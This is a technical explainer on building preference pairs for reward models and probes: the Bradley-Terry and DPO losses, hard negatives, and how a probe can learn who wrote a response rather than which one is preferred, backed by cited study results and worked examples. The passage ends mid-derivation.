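# Choosing rejected responses for preference data: hard negatives, machine-written rejections and probes that learn artifacts

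## What are preference pairs, reward models and probes?

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other marked rejected. Developers train language models on such pairs to improve qualities that have no answer key, such as tone, clarity or helpfulness. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers use comparisons because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write a good one themselves.

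Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from his course on RLHF, includes a pair with the prompt "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase." The chosen response opens "the ocean covers most of our planet, a restless sheet of salt water". The rejected response uses almost the same words, but with ordinary capitals and a full stop after "planet". A language model wrote both, the chosen one with the lowercase instruction in its prompt and the rejected one without it, and a short program can check which one follows the instruction. Other pairs depend on taste. Lambert also compares two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, and no program could settle which is better.

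A negative is any text used as the rejected side of a pair, whether or not a person rejected it. In the ocean pair, the capitalised text is on the rejected side because of the prompt that produced it, not because a person rejected it.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward r. Learning from comparisons requires a rule that links two such numbers to a preference, and most reward models use the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

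P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. Here z is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. If the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one scores 2, the gap is 1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, the predicted chance that the chosen response wins is 1 / 1.37, or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of −1, where the rejected response scores higher, gives 27%.

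Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded outcomes become as probable as possible. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the loss for one pair from that aim:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

A reward gap of 1 gives a loss of about 0.31, a gap of −1 gives 1.31, and a gap of 3 gives only 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still misorders, and pairs already in the right order by a wide gap have almost no further effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences.

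The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general rule that two reward functions imply the same preferences if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself and can't be compared with a score of 3 on another prompt. Scores can still rank responses to the same prompt, which is how developers use them. They train the policy, the language model whose responses are scored, to produce higher-scoring responses, or they sample N responses and keep the highest-scoring one (Best-of-N).

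Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss directly to the policy instead of training a separate reward model. The reward of a response is a constant times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under a frozen reference model. Training raises the reward of chosen responses relative to that of rejected ones.

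### What the loss leaves open

The ocean pair is meant to teach obedience to the lowercase instruction. Its two responses also differ in their number of sentences, and the loss has no term that specifies which difference was intended.

For example, suppose a reward model used only two features of a response, each coded 1 or 0: whether it is all lowercase and whether it is a single sentence. The chosen response has both features and the rejected response has neither. Many sets of weights fit this pair equally well, but some would score a lowercase, two-sentence response (A) above a one-sentence response with capitals (B), and others would score B above A.

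| Weight on lowercase | Weight on single sentence | Gap on the training pair | Loss | Predicted chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 5% |

More data helps only if it breaks the coincidence. A single pair with A chosen and B rejected would count heavily against the bottom row, but a million more pairs with the same coincidence would leave all the rows tied. Authorship can cause the same problem as sentence count. If a person wrote every chosen response and a model wrote every rejected one, authorship fits the labels at least as well as quality does. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, argue from a proof that the reward then picks up every such difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

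### Reward models and linear probes

Real models work with thousands of features that nobody picked by hand. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden activations. Each list holds 2,048 numbers in the smallest model that Li and colleagues used, a version of Qwen3-VL with 2 billion parameters.

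Lambert describes the standard reward model as a language model with a small linear head on top. The head multiplies each activation at the last token by a learned weight and adds up the results. Full fine-tuning adjusts the weights in the head and all the weights in the language model.

A linear probe keeps the head and leaves out the fine-tuning. The language model stays frozen, and training sets only the weights w in

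r = w · h

where h is a list of activations that stands for the response, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. A response has many tokens, so the designer of a probe has to reduce many lists to one, a step known as pooling. Taking the last token alone is one option, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard recipe discards the outputs at all the other tokens. Li and colleagues average over every token of the response. They also read from a layer below the top, because probes on the last layer scored 3 to 7 points lower in their comparison of layers. The SWIFT method, from *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025), joins the activations of all layers and learns a weight for each token, so that some tokens count for more than others.

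With averaging, a probe on the 2-billion-parameter model has 2,048 numbers to train. Li and colleagues estimate that their method uses about a thousandth of the compute of full fine-tuning. But a probe can only reweight what the frozen model already represents, whereas fine-tuning can change the representation. How much this limit reduces accuracy depends on the pairs. Li and colleagues trained models to score text about images, and on 15,000 pairs from the curated dataset RLAIF-V, fine-tuning the whole model raised accuracy by 11 points, to 0.613. When the chosen responses were captions from the web and the negatives were altered versions of those captions, the frozen probe did as well as full fine-tuning.

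The ambiguity in the table above also affects probes, even though they are small. A probe's score gap is w · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)), where w is its weights and h is the model's activations. If the activations encode length or style as well as quality, the probe can use any of them to score the chosen response higher.

### A preference probe in practice

Researchers often use a language model as a judge by showing it two texts, asking which is better and recording the reply. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) built probes to get the judgement from the model's activations instead.

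They put both texts into one prompt, labelled Choice 1 and Choice 2, and add a sentence that declares one of them better. They run this prompt twice, ending the sentence once with "1" and once with "2", and record the activations at that final token. For each ending, they subtract the average activation over the whole dataset, which removes the constant difference between the tokens "1" and "2". They then subtract one run's activations from the other's, which cancels whatever the two runs share. The difference should mostly reflect which declaration fits what the model has learned. A supervised probe is a logistic regression trained on these differences with human labels. An unsupervised probe needs no labels and uses the first principal component of the differences, the direction in which they vary most.

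The probe in this example differs from r = w · h only in that it compares two texts inside a single prompt and doesn't score them separately. The arithmetic is still a weighted sum of activation differences passed through a sigmoid.

On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people had compared, both kinds of probe reached an F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of about 0.8 and beat the judges' ordinary replies. Maiya and colleagues then tested four families of models on six datasets of text quality and common sense. Unsupervised probes beat prompting for every model except the smallest, a Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion parameters. Supervised probes trained on 5,000 labelled examples did better still and beat Gemma 2 models fine-tuned on the same number of examples.

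That last advantage may not hold in general. Maiya and colleagues themselves expect fine-tuning to outperform probes once labels are plentiful. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) compared a probe with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, using the same labels. LoRA reached 0.724 accuracy, compared with 0.634 for the probe.

It is also unclear what the supervised probes had learned. With Llama 3.1 70B, a supervised probe trained on ratings of short stories reached an F1 of 0.79 at picking the sensible endings for a different set of stories. The unsupervised probe reached 0.98 on the same transfer. Supervised probes trained on different datasets pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which Maiya and colleagues attribute to the probes using task-specific information. When the team blocked the models from writing anything to their activations along a probe's direction, the F1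 of the models' ordinary verdicts changed by at most 0.03. A direction in the activations can evidently predict human preferences without the model relying on it for its answer.

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested how much probes depend on surface features. They used LLMBar, a benchmark with an adversarial part in which the answer that looks better is actually worse. The verdicts of 50 judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, and probes on the same judges reached 84.6%, but always choosing the shorter answer reached 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for shuffled labels. Some preference information survived these controls, but a good part of the original 84.6% had depended on surface features rather than quality.

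### Sources, artifacts, shortcuts and hard negatives

The source of a text is the person, model or process that produced it. An artifact is a feature of a text that results from how it was produced and is unrelated to the preference being measured, such as a model's habitual opening phrase. A shortcut is a rule that predicts the labels in the training data without using the intended property.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them. It works on cows in pastures but fails on a cow at the beach. The article's medical example is closer to preference data. A classifier detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict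 pneumonia from that hospital's pneumonia rate. Here the hospital is the source, the token is the artifact, and guessing the diagnosis from the hospital is the shortcut. Testing on held-out scans from the original hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the shortcut works on them too.

Length is a familiar shortcut in preference learning. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which reward models often favoured longer answers even when these were no more helpful. An artifact causes this kind of problem only when it is more common in either the chosen or the rejected responses. If half of the chosen responses and half of the rejected ones come from the same model, with no other pattern to the split, that model's habits don't help predict the label.

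A hard negative is a negative so similar to the chosen response that crude differences do not separate them. For the ocean prompt, a soup recipe would be an easy negative because it is on a different topic. Li and colleagues give a harder example for a photograph of horses, where the chosen caption mentions "a red fence" and the negative is the same caption with a blue fence. A negative on the same topic can still be easy, since a model's answer about the ocean can make all the same points as a person's answer and yet be easy to tell apart by its style.

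The term "hard negative" comes from contrastive learning, which trains a model to place related items near each other and unrelated items far apart. According to *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2020), the most useful negatives have a different label from the reference item but are close to it in the model's current representation. The nearest candidates are also the most likely to be false negatives, which share the reference item's label. In a preference dataset, a false negative is a rejected response that is as good as the chosen one. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly warns that human comparison labels become noisy and expensive if the two responses are too alike. Rejected responses therefore have to be close to the chosen response but still worse, whether they are retrieved, generated or made by editing the chosen response.

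## How are rejected responses chosen for preference datasets?

For each pair in a preference dataset, the developer decides where the two texts come from and which one to reject. People can compare the texts, a reward model can score them, or the developer can fix the outcome in advance, for example by always rejecting the weaker model's text. The table lists the common methods and how the chosen and rejected texts tend to differ, apart from the intended preference.

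| Route | Chosen | Rejected | What else tends to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rank two samples from one model | The sample people prefer | The other sample | Length, formatting or anything else that sways the raters |
| A reward model scores many on-policy samples | A high-scoring sample | The lowest-scoring sample | Features the reward model favours by mistake |
| A stronger model against a weaker one | The stronger model's answer | The weaker model's answer | The two models' habits of layout, length and tone |
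| A human text against a machine answer | The person's text | The model's answer | Authorship and every habit that goes with it |
| A correct answer against a model-written error | The original answer | A copy or rewrite with an error | Traces of the model that rewrote it |
| A relevant answer against unrelated or retrieved text | An answer to the prompt | A text from elsewhere | Topic if the text is unrelated, genre and origin if a search found it |

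Large preference datasets often combine several methods of choosing rejected responses. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes three for the version of Llama 3 that handles images. Annotators compared answers from a changing pool of recent models. Further negatives came from Best-of-N sampling, which Meta calls rejection sampling. Meta also had a language model insert subtle errors, such as a changed object or a mistake in a calculation, into good answers from the fine-tuning data, and used the altered copies as rejected responses. These copies match the chosen answers in topic and mostly in wording, but only they have passed through the editing model. If that model also tidies the phrasing, the tidier phrasing becomes an artifact that marks the rejected response.

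### When one model writes both responses

If one model writes both responses under the same instructions, authorship can't predict the label. How the developer samples them still matters, because a model can only learn preferences about features that differ between the responses in a pair. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) calls these features the dataset's measurable preferences. If the two responses in every pair reflect the same values, whether secular or traditional, the labels can't show which values people prefer.

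To find the measurable preferences, the team converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to represent each input with only a few active features, then expresses the difference with about four of its 32 features. A language model describes each feature in words, and the team keeps a description only if it matches the feature's behaviour on other pairs. None of these steps uses the preference labels, so a developer can run them before paying annotators.

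Movva and colleagues compared two datasets whose annotators were given the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers were sampled independently from 21 language models at high temperature, which makes the output more random. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model prompted to give four answers with diverse values. The PRISM responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged at all with questions on topics such as abortion. The Community Alignment responses differed in content, such as whether they discussed environmental issues or took an optimistic view.

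The researchers consider the sampling strategies only a likely explanation for this contrast, because the datasets also used different models and conversations. In practice, pairing a refusal with an answer can teach a reward model about refusals, but it teaches little about which of two substantive answers people would prefer.

### When the two sides have different sources

A developer can also pair responses from two different models. Huang and Goyal (2025) tested this in *DCRM* with 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. They trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with DPO on several sets of pairs and measured how often a language-model judge preferred its answers to a GPT-4 model's. In the table, AlpacaEval adjusts this win rate for length, and Arena-Hard uses harder prompts.

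| Source of the two responses | How the label is set | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.57 | 8.90 |
| Both from LLaMA-2 itself | Reward model | 22.36 | 16.67 |
| Both from Gemma 2 9B | Reward model | 15.89 | 11.57 |
| Both from Mistral 7B | Reward model | 15.49 | 10.42 |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | Reward model | 14.13 | 10.55 |
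| The same Gemma and Mistral pairs | Gemma always chosen | 13.26 | 6.68 |

The single-source rows had an advantage because Huang and Goyal picked the best and worst of five samples for them but drew only one sample from each model for the mixed pairs. When they instead picked the mixed pair with the widest reward gap from a larger pool, the AlpacaEval result rose to 16.20, slightly above the result for either Gemma or Mistral alone. Mixing sources therefore explains little of the original difference between the single-source and mixed results.

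The last two rows are easier to compare because they use the same texts. The reward model chose Gemma's response in roughly 70% of pairs. Always marking Gemma's response as chosen lowered both scores, and the win rate without the length adjustment fell to 8.99%, below the untrained model's 10.43%. The trained model also picked up Gemma's emoji and formatting. Of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most, five were emoji tokens and most of the others were formatting marks.

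This result has two possible causes. The fixed rule made the source a perfect predictor of the label, but it also reversed about 30% of the reward model's judgements, so wrong labels may have caused some of the damage. The evidence from a second model, LLaMA 3.2 1B, is also unclear because the paper gives two conflicting AlpacaEval scores for the fixed-label dataset, 10.31 and 17.79, and the untrained model's score of 14.15 falls between them.

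He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, ran an experiment that avoids reversed labels. For each prompt, they collected four on-policy answers from Tulu 3 8B, the model they were training, and four answers from other open models. Llama 3.1 70B scored every answer from 0 to 9. In the best mixture, each pair contained one answer from Tulu and one from another model, and the scores decided which was chosen. The researchers then built one dataset in which Tulu's answer was always chosen and another in which it was always rejected. In both, the chosen answers had high scores and the rejected answers had low scores, so the labels still agreed with the scores.

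Across three benchmarks, the mixture averaged 29.39. The average dropped to 23.37 when Tulu's answers were always chosen and to 15.88 when they were always rejected, below Tulu's average of 16.87 before DPO. He and colleagues suspect a shortcut, since all the on-policy answers come from one model and share its habits. They also attribute the larger drop to DPO itself, which lowers the probability of the policy's own outputs when they are always rejected. This second problem doesn't directly affect a probe or a separate reward model, because neither generates text, so the drop to 15.88 probably overstates the harm that the shortcut alone would do to them.

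Pairing answers from different sources caused no such damage when either source could supply the preferred answer. The mixture beat pairs made only of on-policy answers by 2.56 points and pairs made only of outside answers by 1.38. The two poor datasets differed from the mixture in that the source predicted every label.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses replies that real users complained about as rejected responses. GPT-4o found these replies by searching about 148,000 multi-turn ChatGPT conversations for signs of dissatisfaction, such as a request to revise an answer. Its agreement with human annotators on dissatisfaction was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o then summarised what the user seemed to want and wrote the chosen response from a prompt that included this summary and an instruction to keep the answer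 safe.

These 20,281 pairs have an unusually good basis for their rejected responses, which are original ChatGPT replies that real users were unhappy with. But GPT-4o wrote every chosen response, so a reward model could separate the two by detecting GPT-4o's style or the effect of the safety instruction.

Shi and colleagues also made on-policy versions, in which the model they were training wrote both responses and saw the user's wishes only when writing the chosen one. This removes the difference between models, but no user had complained about the new rejected response. The smaller models also followed the summarised wishes only about half the time, so the team had to filter out pairs that failed a check against those wishes.

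On AlpacaEval 2, Qwen 2 scored higher with its on-policy version than with the GPT-4o version (42.6% against 39.4%), but Phi 3 and LLaMA 3 scored higher with the GPT-4o version (34.9% against 29.0% for Phi 3, and 34.2% against 30.1% for LLaMA 3). Each model first learned to reproduce the chosen responses, so copying GPT-4o's better answers could explain the gains of Phi 3 and LLaMA 3, even if the comparison between chosen and rejected responses was no cleaner.

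### Human text against a model's imitation

A response's source also predicts its label every time when people write all the chosen responses and a model writes all the rejected ones. Huang and Goyal tried this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with human solutions as the chosen responses and LLaMA-2's own attempts as the rejected ones. After DPO, the model's accuracy fell from 23.88% to 18.20%. Its answers contained more digits, as the human solutions did, but many were in repetitive and nonsensical calculations.

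In *CARD*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) use human text for personalisation, which aims to make a model write as a particular user would. They group users with similar writing and fine-tune a LoRA adapter on each group's texts. For each prompt, the chosen response is the user's own text and the rejected response is the group model's answer. Song and colleagues argue that this pairing isolates style because both texts respond to the same input. They contrast it with the cruder method of pairing a user's text with a random one, which mixes differences in style with differences in topic.

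Pairing responses to the same prompt roughly controls for topic, but their content can still differ. One of the tasks is to write a Reddit post from a short summary, and a model can easily fill in details that differ from those in the user's post.

People wrote all the chosen responses and the group model wrote all the rejected ones, so a preference for human writing would fit every label without any knowledge of the individual user. Fine-tuning the group model on people's writing probably makes its habits less obvious, but some may remain.

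CARD's architecture has room for such a general preference. While the model writes, CARD adjusts the score of each candidate next token by

adjustment = U(P(h) ⊙ λ)

Here h is the model's hidden activations, which the matrix P reduces to 128 numbers. Each user has a vector λ, and ⊙ multiplies each of the 128 numbers by the matching entry of λ. The matrix U turns the result into changes in the token scores. All users share P and U, so if one of the 128 numbers comes to distinguish human from machine writing, every user's λ can give it a similar weight, and the training loss will fall for all of them.

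Song and colleagues report that removing the user vector on a news headline task lowers ROUGE-1 overlap with the user's real headline from 0.218 to 0.148. The vectors help, but removing one takes away both the user's individual style and any general correction towards human writing. Giving each user a vector learned from someone else would separate these effects. If the score stayed high, most of the benefit would be general.

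That benefit may still be welcome for text generation, since a system that imitates a person should sound less like a machine. But the same pairs would be a problem if used to train a probe for a user's taste. The probe might rank any human text above any machine text, which would make it of little use for ranking drafts by the same model.

### Selecting a pair from a pool of samples

Sampling every response from the policy avoids the authorship problem, but the developer must then choose among many possible pairs. Developers usually score the samples with a reward model, then use the highest-scoring one as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response. The main experiments on how to choose pairs train policies with DPO, so their results apply only indirectly to probes and separate reward models.

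Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that the usual method stops working well when the pool of responses grows. They drew up to 200 responses per prompt and selected seven by reward: the minimum, the maximum, and those closest to the mean (µ), µ ± σ and µ ± 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation. They then trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings, producing 84 policies. The table shows the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates, in per cent, for pairings in which the chosen response was the one with the maximum reward.

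| Position of the rejected response | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Mistral 7B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 43.11 | 16.82 | 33.49 | 15.86 |
| µ − 2σ | 48.12 | 19.07 | 34.23 | 19.59 |
| µ − σ | 47.79 | 18.58 | 31.69 | 17.33 |
| µ | 47.69 | 17.78 | 28.90 | 17.32 |
| µ + σ | 38.14 | 17.58 | 23.28 | 16.08 |
| µ + 2σ | 25.94 | 10.58 | 19.77 | 7.98 |

Xiao and colleagues recommend µ − 2σ, which gave the best results in every column. The exact position matters less for Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose results barely change between µ − 2σ and the mean. All four models did worse with the minimum than with µ − 2σ, and did worst when the rejected response was nearly as good as the chosen one.

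The maximum-minimum pairs also produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues read as a possible sign of overfitting. One would also expect a low loss from easy negatives.

These results also explain why the usual method works with small pools. In a normal distribution, the lowest of five samples averages about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, while the lowest of 200 averages about 2.7 below. For large pools, Xiao and colleagues therefore reject the lowest of just five samples but still choose the best response from the whole pool.

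He and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using their scale from 0 to 9. Pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 gave average results 1.29 points higher than pairs with a gap of 1 and 5.42 points higher than pairs with a gap of 4 or more. Among pairs with similar gaps, those whose chosen response scored at least 8 did 9.35 points better than those whose chosen response scored 6 or less. A response that scores 7 next to a 9 is thus a more useful negative than one that scores 1 next to a 3. When the team applied these rules one after another to a set of 14,000 pairs, the gains were smaller, at 0.45 points for moderate gaps and 1.36 for higher scores.

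A reward gap doesn't show how many irrelevant differences come with it. Huang and Goyal's distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) divides the gap by the overall difference between the two responses:

DCRM = (sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

The edit distance e is the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one response into the other. The term p is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the policy assigns to the two responses before training. Subtracting 0.5 makes the score zero when the rewards are equal, and the 1 prevents division by zero.

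For example, suppose one pair has a reward gap of 0.03, an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 50, so its DCRM is about 0.0075 / 451, or 0.0000166. A second pair has a reward gap of 0.02, an edit distance of 200 and a log-probability difference of 20, so its DCRM is about 0.005 / 221, or 0.0000226. The usual method would select the first pair for its wider reward gap, but the second has the higher DCRM because its reward gap is larger relative to the other differences between its responses.

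Huang and Goyal's best-of-N² pairing considers all N × N ways to pick a chosen and a rejected response from N responses to a prompt, and keeps the pair with the highest DCRM. On LLaMA 3.2's own samples, it raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 22.80% to 24.77%. On LLaMA-2's own samples, it made almost no difference (22.36% and 22.41%), perhaps because those responses were already similar.

The largest gain for LLaMA 3.2 came from the Gemma and Mistral pairs, where the win rate rose from 20.01% to 24.53%. Part of that gain came from having more samples to choose from, since picking the pair with the widest reward gap from the larger pool already gave a win rate of 21.72%.

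When Huang and Goyal dropped the reward gap from the DCRM formula and selected the most similar responses, LLaMA-2's win rate fell from 22.41% to 14.81%, because the method then removed useful differences along with irrelevant ones. When they dropped the edit distance instead, the win rate rose to 24.04%, but the Arena-Hard result fell from 16.07% to 14.61%. Across all their datasets, average DCRM correlated with improvement at 0.59 on AlpacaEval, 0.49 on Arena-Hard and only 0.20 on MT-Bench.

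DCRM can also miss artifacts that repeat across a dataset, because it scores each pair separately. If every rejected response began with the same extra word, that word would add only about one token to each pair's edit distance, yet it would predict every label.

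## Why can a probe learn who wrote a response instead of which one is preferred?

A probe trained to fit preference labels gives weight to any feature that is more common in either the chosen or the rejected responses, whether or not anyone cares about that feature. The weight depends on how uneven the feature is. If every rejected response began with an extra word, the probe would learn to use it, but the word would be easy to find and delete. Authorship leaves fainter traces, such as favourite phrases, typical lengths and layout habits, which the probe learns for the same reason and which are much harder to remove completely.

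### The score that fits the labels best

Li and colleagues trained the caption probes described earlier on human-written captions for photographs from the public PixMo dataset. Most of the rejected responses were altered copies of those captions. Unlike the standard Bradley-Terry loss, theirs multiplies every reward gap by a constant β (they used 0.1) and compares each chosen caption with all eight rejected captions in a small batch, not only with its own.

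Let p(y|x) be the probability that the process behind the chosen responses produces text y for prompt x, and let q(y|x) be the same probability for the process behind the rejected responses. Li and colleagues prove that, under conditions discussed below, the lowest possible loss belongs to the score

s(x, y) = (1/β) log[p(y|x) / q(y|x)] + C

where C is a constant that has no effect on rankings. A text scores highly if the process behind the chosen responses is much more likely to produce it than the process behind the rejected ones.

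The proof considers any two texts, a and b. In a large dataset, a is the chosen text and b the rejected one in proportion to p(a) × q(b), and the reverse happens in proportion to p(b) × q(a). The loss is lowest when the predicted chance that a wins equals the share of these cases in which a really is the chosen text:

sigmoid(β(s(a) − s(b))) = p(a)q(b) / [p(a)q(b) + p(b)q(a)]

Undoing the sigmoid gives

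β(s(a) − s(b)) = log[p(a)/q(a)] − log[p(b)/q(b)]

If each text's score is its own log ratio divided by β, this equation holds for every pair of texts at once.

For example, suppose only two responses exist, a and b. The process behind the chosen side produces a 80% of the time and b 20% of the time, and the process behind the rejected side does the reverse. With β = 1 and C = 0, a scores log 4, or 1.39, and b scores −1.39. The gap of 2.77 corresponds to a 94% chance that a is chosen over b. This matches the data, where a is the chosen response in 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, of the pairs that contain both.

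This formula has no term for preference. If the process that generated the chosen responses produces more accurate answers, accuracy raises the score, but so does every other feature typical of that process's responses.

Small writing habits can also add up. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log ratio is the sum of the tokens' log ratios. If each token in a 200-token answer were only 5% more probable in a person's writing than in a model's, the whole answer would be about 17,000 times more probable, a log ratio of 9.8. A probe can't recover this sum exactly, but authorship can still be a strong signal even when no single phrase identifies the writer.

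### When the formula applies

The proof assumes that the score can be any function of the text, that the two texts in a comparison are independent, and that each process could produce any text the other produces. Li and colleagues point out that their own training departs from all three assumptions.

In a batch of eight, one of each chosen caption's eight comparisons is with its own altered copy, so 12.5% of the comparisons are not independent. In the example above, including these comparisons would reduce the best gap from 2.77 to 2.40 if every rejected text were an edit that turned a into b or b into a.

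Some of the rejected captions also belong to a different photograph and could not appear as the human caption for this one. The ratio for such a caption is zero, so no finite score is low enough, and only the limits on the probe's weights stop the gap from growing. The probe is also linear, so it can't represent every possible score. Li and colleagues therefore take the formula to describe what most of the comparisons reward, not the probe they end up with.

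Pairs of human and machine answers to the same prompt fit the independence assumption better, because the model usually writes its answer without seeing the person's. Li and colleagues show that the formula holds for a single prompt under that condition, although C can differ between prompts.

The formula does not apply to pairs that annotators or other judges have ranked. Suppose a person's answer and a model's answer are equally good. If annotators judge only quality, they choose each answer half the time, and the best reward gap is 0 however different the two styles are. If the developer always marks the person's answer as chosen, the best gap is the difference between the two answers' log ratios, which may be very large.

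*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough annotated comparisons, the estimated reward converges to the real one, up to a constant. The error bound gets worse as the outcome of a comparison becomes nearly certain, which suggests comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. The outcome is always certain when the developer labels responses as preferred or rejected according to who wrote them.

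Judged labels offer less protection if no single score per response can describe people's preferences, as when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best Bradley-Terry reward model then depends on the distribution the responses come from. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly notes that the source of the rejected responses determines which distinctions a reward model can learn.

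A score that identifies the source of a text can be useful. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) build a reward model to measure the difference between two policies, and use it to guide a policy in training towards a target policy with the desired behaviour. This makes sense when the developer wants the policy to resemble the target, but less sense when a probe trained on human and machine text has to rank several drafts by one model.

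### An illustrative example with two features

The formula also shows how an artifact can outweigh a real preference. As an invented example, suppose β is 1 and responses have just two features, which are independent among chosen responses and among rejected ones. The first, a marker of machine style, appears in 95% of rejected responses and 5% of chosen ones. The second, a quality people prefer, appears in 60% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones.

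| Response | Share of chosen responses | Share of rejected responses | Best score (C = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marker, has the quality | 57% | 2% | 3.35 |
| No marker, lacks the quality | 38% | 3% | 2.54 |
| Marker, has the quality | 3% | 38% | −2.54 |
| Marker, lacks the quality | 2% | 57% | −3.35 |

Lacking the marker raises a response's score by 2 × log(0.95/0.05), or 5.89, while having the quality raises it by 2 × log(0.6/0.4), or 0.81. Style counts about seven times as much as quality. A response that lacks both the marker and the quality scores 5.08 higher than one that has both, which gives it a 99.4% chance of winning.

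Accuracy on pairs from the same dataset would not reveal the problem, because the marker alone orders 95% of them correctly. Adding the quality raises that only to 96% (both figures count ties as half).

Suppose the developer changes the data so that half of the chosen responses and half of the rejected ones carry the marker, regardless of quality. The marker's contribution falls to zero, and only the 0.81 for quality remains. Accuracy on the new pairs falls to 60%, although the score now ranks responses by the quality that people prefer. A drop in accuracy after such a change can therefore mean that the data have improved.

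The original score would still work if every candidate response carried the marker equally. The 5.89 would cancel, and the candidate with the quality would score 0.81 higher. A policy's own samples may not meet this condition, even though one model wrote them all. If machine style is a matter of degree, the samples can differ in it, and even a modest difference could outweigh the quality.

### When an artifact drops out of the score

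The developer in the example equalised the marker regardless of quality, and that detail matters. If c is the content of a response and n is an artifact, the log ratio splits into two parts:

log[p(c, n) / q(c, n)] = log[p(c) / q(c)] + log[p(n|c) / q(n|c)]

The artifact has no effect when the second part is zero, which requires the artifact to be equally common in chosen and rejected responses with the same content. Li and colleagues show with a counterexample that equal frequency overall is not enough. The table presents their counterexample using two kinds of content, A and B, and two lengths.

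| Response | Share of chosen responses | Share of rejected responses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, short | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| A, long | 10% | 40% | 1/4 |
| B, short | 10% | 40% | 1/4 |
| B, long | 40% | 10% | 4 |

Length is balanced overall, since half of the chosen responses and half of the rejected ones are short. Yet the best score rates short responses 2.77 higher than long ones when the content is A, and 2.77 lower when it is B. The same can happen with authorship. If a model's text is usually chosen for coding prompts and usually rejected for creative ones, it may be chosen and rejected equally often overall, but a sufficiently flexible score can still use authorship for both kinds of prompt.

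In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid a fixed difference in source by taking both chosen and rejected responses from web text. They use the true continuation of a passage as the chosen response and continuations of other passages as the rejected ones. Each continuation is chosen for its own passage and rejected for others, so its author, style or length alone can't predict the label.

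The March 2026 version of the paper argues only informally that these surface features don't reveal the answer. Li and colleagues credit a later conference version with an invariance theorem, which gives the weight of a nuisance feature (one that ought not to matter) in the ideal score. All five also co-wrote that paper, so the theorem and their own formula are not independent results.

The informal argument has a limit, because style can still help if it links a continuation to its passage. If a passage is full of equations in an unusual notation, a continuation in the same notation is more likely to be the true one. A model could learn to match notation without checking whether the mathematics follows.

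### What a linear probe learns

A linear probe can't represent every log ratio, so Li and colleagues derive a separate result for it. They add a penalty on large weights, which in its simplest form is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. The best weights w then satisfy

w = (β/λ) × average of [sigmoid(−β w · d) × d]

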